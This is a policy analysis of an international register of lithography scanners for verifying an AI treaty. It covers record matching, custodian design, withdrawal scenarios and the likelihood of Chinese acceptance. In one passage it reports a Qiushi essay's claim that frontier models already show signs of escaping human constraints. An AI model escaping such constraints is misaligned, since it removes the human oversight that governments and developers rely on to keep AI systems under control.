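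Reports on chemicals disagree even more often. For 2023, governments declared 807 transfers of the less tightly controlled chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies (OPCW, 2025). The rate was 71% for 2019, and the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes earlier years as similar.

Records for the most tightly controlled chemicals match far more often. Governments declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. The numbers are small, but the way governments report probably explains much of the difference. For the other chemicals, each government adds up a year's trade with each partner, so one wrong weight or misidentified chemical makes the total wrong. In an example from OPCW (2022) guidance, a correction cuts a discrepancy from 35 tonnes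 to 15, which is small enough for the secretariat to disregard. A scanner register couldn't ignore small differences in this way, because the smallest possible difference would be a whole machine.

Scanners should be easier to match across records than most chemicals or nuclear material, because each scanner already has a serial number and stays in one piece, at least on paper. Nuclear shippers can split or merge batches, and the receiver may rename what arrives. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) looks at using container numbers to help match these records.

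The error rate matters because inspectors have to distinguish cheating from mistakes. If 70% of entries in a register of 4,000 scanners disagreed, inspectors would have 2,800 mismatches to explain, and one hidden scanner could easily go unnoticed among them. If one in 29 disagreed, they would have about 140. These rates are only a rough guide, because they come from a year's chemical shipments rather than a standing stock of machines.

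Narcotics control offers a way to prevent some errors before the goods move. The importing government issues a permit, and the exporting government must check that it is genuine before issuing an export permit. Both governments later report their trade to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that investigates discrepancies. A scanner treaty could require the same two permits, each showing the scanner's serial number and the site code.

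Even with permits, the reports often disagree. In the 2023 figures for psychotropic substances, which include many sedatives and stimulants, INCB found 685 discrepancies involving 117 countries and territories. It also queried 32 countries about their trade in narcotic drugs. The 21 that had replied by November 2024 mostly blamed clerical errors, incomplete forms or mistakenly listing a transit country as the buyer or seller. A scanner shipped through Singapore could lead to the same transit-country mistake.

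Very few of these discrepancies seem to involve crime. The board knew of only one recent case of psychotropic substances being diverted from legal international trade, and UN News (2026) reports that the board still considers diversion of legally made narcotics "very low". That is encouraging, but the board helps to run the system it is judging, and 49 of the 114 governments it asked about discrepancies for 2022 had not replied. Traffickers also have less need to steal legal drugs when they can make synthetic ones, just as a country that builds its own scanners has less need to divert imported ones.

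### When are two sources really two?

Two reports are independent if no one person or government can easily make both wrong in the same way. Reports from a manufacturer and a national authority can fail this test even if neither party means to lie, because one may copy the other.

Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the receiver of nuclear material first report the sender's figures and batch name, then send any corrections. This makes the two reports easier to match, but the first report of an arrival then mostly repeats the shipping papers. For scanners, fab staff should instead report the serial number they read on the machine itself. The manufacturer's evidence also varies in strength. An engineer who has visited a scanner has seen where it is, while an order for spare parts shows only where the customer wanted them sent.

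Pressure from governments is harder to deal with, and it depends on where the scanner is and who built it:

| Scanner | Who could influence both reports? |
| --- | --- |
| ASML machine in a Chinese fab | China controls one report and could threaten ASML's sales to influence the other |
| ASML machine in an American fab | The United States, to some extent, because ASML depends on American technology |
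| Nikon machine in a Japanese fab | Japan, which has legal power over the fab and the manufacturer |
| Aishengna machine in a Chinese fab | China, which owns the manufacturer |

The two-source check is weakest for Chinese-made machines in China and strongest for ASML's machines there, because the Dutch government has no obvious reason to help China hide an ASML machine. If Aishengna delivers what it plans and China imports no more immersion scanners, manufacturers outside China could still report on about 93% of the country's immersion scanners at the end of 2027. If Aishengna then built 20 scanners a year for five years, that share would fall to 73%.

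Inspectors at Aishengna's factory gate could supply the missing second source, as long as they recorded each serial number themselves. If they worked from the company's own list of finished machines, there would still be only one source.

### If the manufacturer has to stop servicing

If the MATCH Act or a similar law stopped ASML from servicing scanners in China, the company's sales records would still be useful, because a government would have to explain any serial number in them that was missing from its first declaration. But ASML would soon know little about where the scanners had since gone.

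Suppose owners in the invented country with 212 scanners legitimately move, resell or scrap 2% of them a year. After five years without service visits, about 20 of the manufacturers' entries would be out of date. A scanner that had gone to a secret fab would look much like those 20 legitimate cases.

The damage depends partly on timing. If the treaty's first count came before the ban, the secretariat would have a matched list to start from, and inspectors could update it. If the ban came first, the addresses held by the manufacturers would already be old when the register opened. Another firm could take over the servicing and reporting, but if that firm were Aishengna, China could influence both reports.

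### If a veto blocks the secretariat

The secretariat should not need anyone's approval to compare the lists. The treaty could require it to do so every quarter and report each mismatch to the governments concerned, with no vote at any stage.

Narcotics control provides a mild test of this idea. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, in which governments set UN drug policy, had always adopted its resolutions by consensus until 2024, when it had to vote on two of them. In 2025 members demanded votes on every draft, according to INCB (2026). But routine work continued that year, with more than 190 countries and territories using the INCB's online system to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments of chemicals that can be used to make drugs, the UN reports.

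The board's monitoring duties come from the treaties, so it doesn't need a new resolution every year to collect reports. But the commission could also settle its disputes by voting, which a council run by two governments with vetoes could not do. Because a veto over the budget could also stop the comparison, the treaty should fix the secretariat's basic funding in advance. If the office closed anyway, exporting and importing governments could compare serial numbers directly, though only in pairs.

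A government might also try to block the process by not reporting. When a country fails to estimate how much of a narcotic drug it legitimately needs, INCB sets the figure itself, as it did for 33 countries in 2024. The scanner secretariat could likewise use the manufacturers' list as the record until the national authority sent its own.

None of this would get an inspector into a fab if a veto stopped the visit. Syria shows how long known gaps in a declaration can go unresolved when a government won't cooperate. By the end of 2024, it had amended its initial declaration of chemical weapons 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and six previously undeclared chemical agents, according to the OPCW. The OPCW's secretariat had raised 26 issues over more than ten years, and 19 were still unresolved. Inspectors had no realistic chance of learning the rest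 until the government fell in December 2024.

### If a country leaves

North Korea is the best-known case of a country leaving an inspection system while its accounts were in dispute. It sent the IAEA its initial report on nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and inspectors began to check it that month. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that the plutonium and waste North Korea declared did not match the agency's own analysis, which suggested there was more plutonium. The agency asked to see two more sites but did not get the access it needed.

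At the end of 2002 North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. The IAEA's Board then confirmed that the safeguards agreement was still "binding and in force", but North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), wrote that the country no longer had any legal relationship with the IAEA.

Legal arguments could not get the inspectors back into North Korea, but the agency still had evidence of the mismatch because it held a copy of the 1992 declaration and its own measurements. A scanner treaty should state that the secretariat keeps a departing country's records. The secretariat should also physically have the records before any country leaves, because that country may not accept that the rule still applies.

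The combined design protects secrets by leaving the addresses with the national authority, which is a weakness if a country withdraws. If the country in the example did so, the secretariat would have 205 declared serial numbers, their site codes and the dates of the last inspections, but it might not know where the sites were. The manufacturers could supply many of the addresses, but not for machines that had been moved without their knowledge.

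The emergency copy split among several institutions would fill this gap if the country updated it every quarter and inspectors regularly tested it. The treaty should let the holders combine their shares as soon as a country gives notice of withdrawal. If it required a new vote, the veto problem would return when the records were most needed. Some countries might refuse to deposit a copy on these terms, since leaving the treaty would expose their fabs to the governments they had fallen out with.

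Exporters would also keep their own evidence. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the United States has sent more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. The IAEA's transit matching compares the American shipments with the foreign receipts. Dutch and Japanese sales records could likewise show which scanners a country leaving the treaty had bought, though they would not cover any it had built itself.

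### How the options compare

| | National authority alone | Secretariat alone | Manufacturers alone | Combined design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Can cover every scanner, but misses those that owners or the government hide | Covers what governments report, and can match exports with imports | Covers each company's sales, but loses track of resold and scrapped machines | Covers imported scanners well; needs factory inspectors for domestic ones |
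| Secrecy | Best, because the file stays at home | Weakest if it holds every detail in one place | Customers' records are open to pressure from the manufacturer's government | Secretariat lacks addresses, but more institutions handle some of the data |
| Resistance to false reports | Can catch firms, but not its own government | Can catch some cross-border lies | Can expose a missing import, but nobody checks the company | Strong unless one government can influence both reports |
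| Survival of a crisis | The file leaves with the country | Keeps its copy, but a veto may stop it from acting | Keeps sales records, but addresses go out of date without servicing | Usually loses only one source at a time; needs the emergency copy for addresses |

The table assumes that the secretariat working alone would receive full declarations. If it held only serial numbers and site codes, it would protect secrets about as well as the combined design, but it would still have no manufacturers' list to compare with the governments' reports.

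Having more record-keepers also creates more places from which the records could be stolen or leaked. If an authority, a manufacturer and a secretariat each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. Most of that risk exists without a treaty, though, because ASML already knows where it installed its scanners and governments already have export and customs files. The main new target would be the secretariat's list, so it should not contain the scanners' addresses.

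## Would China accept such a register?

No Chinese official or expert appears to have commented publicly on a register of scanners, so China's position has to be inferred from its government's statements on AI and export controls, its laws, and its conduct under other treaties. This evidence suggests that Beijing would refuse a register that left the United States free to use the entries against Chinese fabs. It might accept a narrower one as part of a larger bargain.

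### What Beijing says about AI risk

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually blunt warning by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and that no country can handle such dangers alone. A shorter article on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), repeated the passage eleven days later.

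China's leaders have made milder statements along the same lines. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects about a dozen by officials and scientists, including a July speech in which Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring" and early warning to keep AI under human control. MIRI wants a treaty and was looking for encouraging quotations, but none of them mentions chipmaking equipment or foreign inspectors.

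Qing Yuan's practical advice is much more cautious than the warning: governments should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, build trust from there, and let each country choose its own way of regulating AI. The essay also blames unnamed countries for repeated rounds of unilateral export controls. It is good evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously. But a scanner register is among the most sensitive subjects in AI diplomacy, so the essay is poor evidence that Beijing would open its fabs.

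Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. A register would at least avoid that obstacle, because counting scanners requires access to neither. The Chinese and US governments could raise the idea in the official dialogue on AI that they agreed in May 2026 to hold. CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University, has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington (CISS 2026).

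### The Chinese case against signing

China's first concern might be the EUV scanners, since ASML counts more than 300 in use in other countries and none in China. If China signed a treaty that listed them, it would be accepting Western dominance as the starting point for any later limits.

The timing would make this worse, because China hopes to catch up soon. Che and Chen reported in March 2026 that the heads of three leading Chinese chip companies had urged the government to pool national resources and develop working lithography systems by 2030. Zhang quotes an industry figure who expects Chinese scanners to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If a treaty took its first count at the end of 2027 and then halted new installations, Shanghai Aishengna would have delivered about 25 immersion scanners. At its planned rate for 2027, it would lose another 20 sales for every year of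 the halt, while the EUV scanners abroad kept working. MIRI's draft is less drastic, but its consensus rule would let the United States block any delivery from Aishengna to a Chinese fab.

The register would also help American officials decide which Chinese fabs to restrict. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that the Chinese chipmaker Huali is preparing a 7-nanometre production line in Shanghai. Huali's fab is not on the main US trade blacklist, and the committee complains that the fab may have all the machines it needs by the time Washington and its allies agree to restrict it. With a register updated every 90 days, officials could have seen the scanners arriving and acted earlier. The prospect of earlier restrictions would give China a reason not to sign.

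An honest entry in the upgrade field would also show the United States which second-hand parts Chinese fabs use to get around the controls, and therefore which parts to restrict next.

China's own machines are even more sensitive. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion scanners by July, and that experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, are reportedly guiding the programme. The machines are now in trials at a fab. If their status in the register changed from "installed" to "in production", foreign governments would know that the trials had worked. After two years without a change, they would conclude that the export controls were working and should be tightened.

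Chinese reactions to the MATCH Act show how such officials might argue. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill passed. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Ma that Washington was demanding that other countries, even allies, "provide information and regulatory support". Jian Junbo of Fudan University objected that a servicing ban could leave Chinese customers unable to run machines they had paid for. Ma writes for Global Times, a state newspaper that was very unlikely to print an expert who disagreed. But Zhou's complaint about information is close to an objection to a register.

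Beijing would also look at who else supplied the data. Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for chips and AI, and its members include Japan and South Korea. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that the Dutch joined in June, although the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists them as a founder. Taiwan takes part as a guest. Every non-Chinese company that sells immersion or EUV scanners is therefore based in a member country, and most of the other governments with many scanners to declare are members.

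The group's declaration is not binding and, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, introduces no new chip policies. China would still have reason to worry about these governments sharing information. Qing Yuan complains, without naming Pax Silica, about small "clubs" that bypass the United Nations and exclude developing countries.

### Is the problem the imbalance or the use of the data?

The objection that a register would put Western dominance on record is probably the weakest of these. Much of the imbalance is already public, and the House committee openly calls it "powerful leverage" over China's AI ambitions. Chinese authors publicise it too. Wang and Jiang, of Fudan University, stress that a few countries and companies hold most of the advantages in computing power. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the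 industry's venture capital. In a speech to the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, the Chinese delegation warns against letting a few countries monopolise AI and its governance (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*).

These complaints support China's demand for fairer access to AI. An official list of who owns the world's scanners would give Chinese diplomats better figures for the same argument.

For immersion scanners, the list would not even make China look weak, and it would alarm Washington more than it would embarrass Beijing. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese purchases of a single model equalled more than two-thirds of ASML's worldwide immersion sales in 2024 and 2025.

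The objection about how others would use the data is much stronger, since AEI has already used a rough estimate of China's fleet to argue for a servicing ban. The harm is also hard to undo, because American officials would still know the addresses of China's fabs even if China left the treaty.

The United States would learn more from the register about some scanners than about others. ASML knows where it delivered its scanners, and American intelligence agencies presumably know China's large fabs. The register would add more about resold and upgraded scanners, and most about those that Aishengna makes. Beijing would therefore fight hardest over declaring these machines. The other parties would also need those declarations most, because foreign manufacturers know little or nothing about the machines.

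The fear of a freeze is reasonable too, but a freeze would come from the treaty's limits rather than from the register. Negotiators could agree to count scanners for several years before discussing any cap, although a Chinese official might suspect that the counting was meant to lead to one.

### Who can look inside a Chinese fab today?

American officials already try to check where chipmaking equipment in China ends up. Under a 2004 understanding, they ask China's commerce ministry to arrange "end-use visits" to the companies concerned. The House committee complains that these visits are slow and escorted. Escorts are normal for international inspectors too. The delay matters more, because several weeks' notice might be enough to take a scanner apart and move it.

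Even a prompt visit might not show which fab a scanner serves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) describes a "wafer bridge" that connects a restricted SMIC fab to an unrestricted one next door. A scanner could be in the unrestricted fab, as its licence required, and still process wafers for the restricted one. The register would have the same problem if it gave the two buildings separate site codes, so it should treat connected fabs as one site.

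China sped up the visits when delay put its companies at risk of being blacklisted. In October 2022 the United States made a rule that a Chinese company on its watch list would move to a trade blacklist if Beijing's lack of cooperation held up a check for 60 days. The South China Morning Post reported that the American officials who carry out the checks in Beijing suddenly became busy. That December, Washington took about two dozen Chinese companies and institutions off the watch list after successful checks.

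This episode suggests that the delays are at least partly a choice, and that Beijing weighs the consequences of refusing. But it is a limited guide to how China would treat inspectors under a treaty, because end-use visits enforce American law on Chinese soil and no Chinese official inspects Intel's fabs in return. China would have agreed to treaty inspections, and they would apply to both countries.

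Chinese law would be a serious obstacle to a register without a treaty. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies unless the authorities approve. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science, technology and economic development, which could easily include Aishengna's trials. Officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret, so a fab manager would be unwise to answer a foreign questionnaire without government orders.

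A decree issued in April 2026 applies more directly to supply chains. Article 13 lets the authorities act against anyone who unlawfully collects information about supply chains in China, according to *中国『産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安全に関する国務院の規定』を公布* (2026), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls. Article 15 lets them question foreign companies and copy their documents if those companies harm Chinese firms by breaking off normal business. Huld's *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* (2026) reports concern among foreign companies that the rules could be applied to people who investigate Chinese supply chains. The government has not yet named the "key sectors" that the decree protects. The law firm Faegre Drinker expects new limits on collecting data in those sectors and sending it abroad (*China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*, 2026).

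An ASML engineer who reported a Chinese scanner's address to an international body could get into legal trouble under these rules. But the Data Security Law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, and Beijing can write new rules. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before it ratified the chemical weapons ban. The laws give China good reasons to refuse informal reporting by ASML, but they would not stop it from joining a treaty.

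### China's record under other treaties

China has accepted foreign inspectors for decades, usually with some conditions.

| System | What China accepted | Where it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons ban | Ratified in April 1997; declared former production sites and has received hundreds of inspections | The United States says it cannot certify that China is complying |
| IAEA safeguards | Voluntary agreement in force since 1989; Additional Protocol since 2002 | Decides which sites to offer; its protocol mainly covers dealings with countries without nuclear weapons |
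| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996; agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory | Has not ratified; its first station was certified only in December 2016 |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Reported from the register's first year, 1993 | Stopped in 1998 and resumed in 2007 |
| US-Russian nuclear arms talks | Nothing | Refused American calls to join in 2019 and 2020, and again in 2025 |

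The chemical weapons ban is the best precedent for a scanner treaty, because its declarations and inspections are compulsory and cover ordinary industry. It also holds the United States to the same duties as China. China had something to gain too, because the treaty obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. American doubts about China's compliance mostly concern research on toxins and drugs that could serve as weapons. These doubts remain unproven, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another.

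If somebody did demand an inspection, China could not veto it. The inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council voted against it within 12 hours. China accepted this rule for its chemical plants, so it would be hard to believe China if it said it could never accept inspections without a veto.

China bargained harder over the test ban. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched it with American advisers and found none, but Washington did not apologise. In the test ban talks, China opposed letting governments use their own intelligence to trigger inspections and wanted inspections to be hard to approve. The final text allows evidence from national monitoring, such as satellites, but requires 30 of the 51 Executive Council members to vote for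 an inspection. China would probably seek a similar rule for scanners, especially if the first evidence of a hidden fab was likely to come from American spies.

China's reports on plutonium are a worse sign. In the late 1990s it joined eight other countries in a voluntary arrangement to tell the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium they held. It reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016 and then stopped, without a public explanation. At the time, it was building reactors and reprocessing plants that could give it much more plutonium. If reporting to the scanner register were also voluntary, China might share its figures while its domestic industry was small and stop once the industry became important.

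China stopped reporting to the UN arms register in 1998. It said this was because the United States had begun to list its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regarded as treating the island as a state. China resumed reporting in 2007, after Washington had stopped listing the sales. A scanner register could cause the same dispute as soon as ASML reported a delivery to TSMC in Taiwan. Using the IAEA's wording for Taiwan would help, as would site codes that do not name a country. Negotiators should settle the wording before the first report, because if reports were due every 90 days, a nine-year dispute would leave about 36 updates missing.

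American arms sales to Taiwan also led China to suspend nuclear arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024. China has refused to join talks with Russia and the United States for a different reason, which is that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In 2020 independent estimates gave China about 320 warheads and the other two around 6,000 each. Chinese officials said they would gladly join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Chinese arms control experts have also long defended secrecy about the number of weapons as protection for a small force.

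That reasoning would apply easily to EUV scanners, of which China has none, but it fits immersion scanners badly because China has one of the world's largest fleets of them. Secrecy still protects the weaker side when its rival is looking for machines to disable, even if the rival would do so by banning servicing rather than by launching missiles.

### What could China get in return?

Judging by its record, China seems more willing to be inspected when everyone faces the same rules and when it gets something it wants. The four main concessions it could be offered would each meet resistance in Washington or The Hague.

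China might ask for an equal view of American and Taiwanese capacity. It would declare no EUV scanners of its own and, if it received all the other parties' entries, would learn where more than 300 of the machines were and which were working. It would also learn whether the United States was building new capacity while asking others to stop. American officials would object that they were giving a rival a map of the West's most valuable fabs, and Taiwan would object even more strongly. The Dutch would have to pass on information about ASML's customers in Taiwan and South Korea, who might then trust the company less. A compromise would be to give China only national totals and let inspectors, some of them Chinese, check a random sample of the entries.

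China would also like a veto. It has one in the UN Security Council and would have one under MIRI's draft. The United States would accept a veto for itself more readily than one that let Beijing block an inspection of a suspected fab. The Dutch government already opposes Washington's attempt to control ASML's exports from abroad, and Ma reports that it is considering countermeasures with the EU. It is unlikely to welcome a treaty that let both Washington and Beijing decide which scanners ASML could ship. The test ban's voting rule could be a compromise for inspections, while the exporting country could continue to decide on transfers.

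The third concession, a ban on using the register for export controls, would deal directly with China's best objection. The treaty could forbid parties to use an entry to deny a licence, blacklist a company or stop servicing scanners. But China would have trouble enforcing the ban. If Washington blacklisted Huali a month after its scanners appeared in the register, American officials could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had got the idea from a satellite photograph or a newspaper. Congress could also pass a law that ignored the ban.

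American officials would object to the ban because they would have to overlook violations they had seen themselves. If the register showed that a Chinese company had moved an ASML scanner to a fab its licence did not allow, Dutch licensing officials would likewise have to approve the company's next application as if they did not know. An exception for proven violations of existing licences would help, but it might cover many of the cases that worry China.

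Keeping the useful details away from export-control officials altogether would be more reliable. The combined design does this by leaving addresses and upgrades with the national authority. The treaty could then ban inspectors from telling their governments what they saw at the fabs, and penalize any who did.

The ban should apply to China too. On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft suggests that Beijing objects more to American export controls than to export controls in general. It also gives Washington and The Hague a reason to want a mutual ban, since China could otherwise use their scanner records to decide where restricting rare earths would hurt most.

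Guaranteed supply or servicing is the last of the four and perhaps the most valuable. Parties could promise that manufacturers would maintain every scanner in the register as long as its owner kept to the treaty. A Chinese fab would then have a reason to declare its machines, because an undeclared scanner would get no parts. The manufacturer would also report to the secretariat on each service visit.

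Many in Washington, including the House committee, would see this as giving up their best leverage. McGuire (2025), a former US official, argued in the testimony *Protecting the Foundation* for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch would welcome the business but would want to keep the right to refuse a licence for security reasons. They also could not make the promise alone, because ASML builds the light sources for its scanners in California.

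China might have its own doubts about such a promise. @lithos_graphein argues that selling China some immersion scanners would keep any Chinese rival out of the market, and cites Nikon, which builds good immersion scanners but cannot get them into advanced fabs. If that is right, guaranteed servicing would help Western manufacturers keep their lead. But China could accept the help and continue developing its own machines. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said the purpose of imported AI chips is "to catch up better".

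Neither side would want to deliver first, so they could exchange disclosure for servicing in stages, much as Philippe and colleagues proposed to open North Korea's declaration one site at a time. Suppose China has 300 immersion scanners and commits to the whole list at the start. Every six months it opens the entries for 30 of them, and manufacturers guarantee to service those 30. If the United States broke the deal after 18 months, it would have learned the addresses of only 90 scanners. If China stopped opening entries, the guarantee would not extend to any more scanners. The full exchange would take five years, which may be too slow for a treaty on fast-moving AI, but the batches could be larger or more frequent.

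These concessions might be enough if Beijing believed its own journal's warning about human survival and saw the United States accept painful limits too, but not if it thought the wider treaty was meant to keep China behind.

### Which custodian would Beijing dislike least?

Beijing would probably object most to the manufacturers keeping the records. ASML and Nikon answer to governments in Pax Silica, and Washington could press ASML to hand over its records. Chinese officials would not object on those grounds to Aishengna keeping its own records, but nobody else would trust them.

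China would prefer to have its own national authority keep the records. This would fit its data laws and its insistence on each country's right to choose its own rules. China already has officials who compile declarations for the chemical weapons inspectorate and the IAEA. If other parties insisted on an international body as well, Beijing might propose the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it set up in Shanghai in 2026. Chen (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths for China to lead global AI governance"), describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, open to all countries, with work on rules, standards, training and joint research. Chen does not mention inspections. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to send its scanner records to a body based in the other country.

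The council in MIRI's draft would give China a veto and equal rank with the United States. But a body run by two governments is hard to reconcile with China's official complaints about small clubs. Beijing might overlook that to gain a veto, but not the veto the United States would also have over Aishengna's deliveries. A secretariat linked to the United Nations would suit China's stated position better. Chen calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, and China already works with the IAEA.

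Beijing would therefore probably object least to a version of the combined design in which a Chinese authority records the scanners' addresses and upgrades and the secretariat is linked to the UN. It could probably tolerate a second list from ASML and Nikon, at least of the machines they had delivered, because those records are already outside China. It would find inspectors at Aishengna's factory gate much harder to accept, and might agree to them only if Chinese inspectors were allowed at ASML's.
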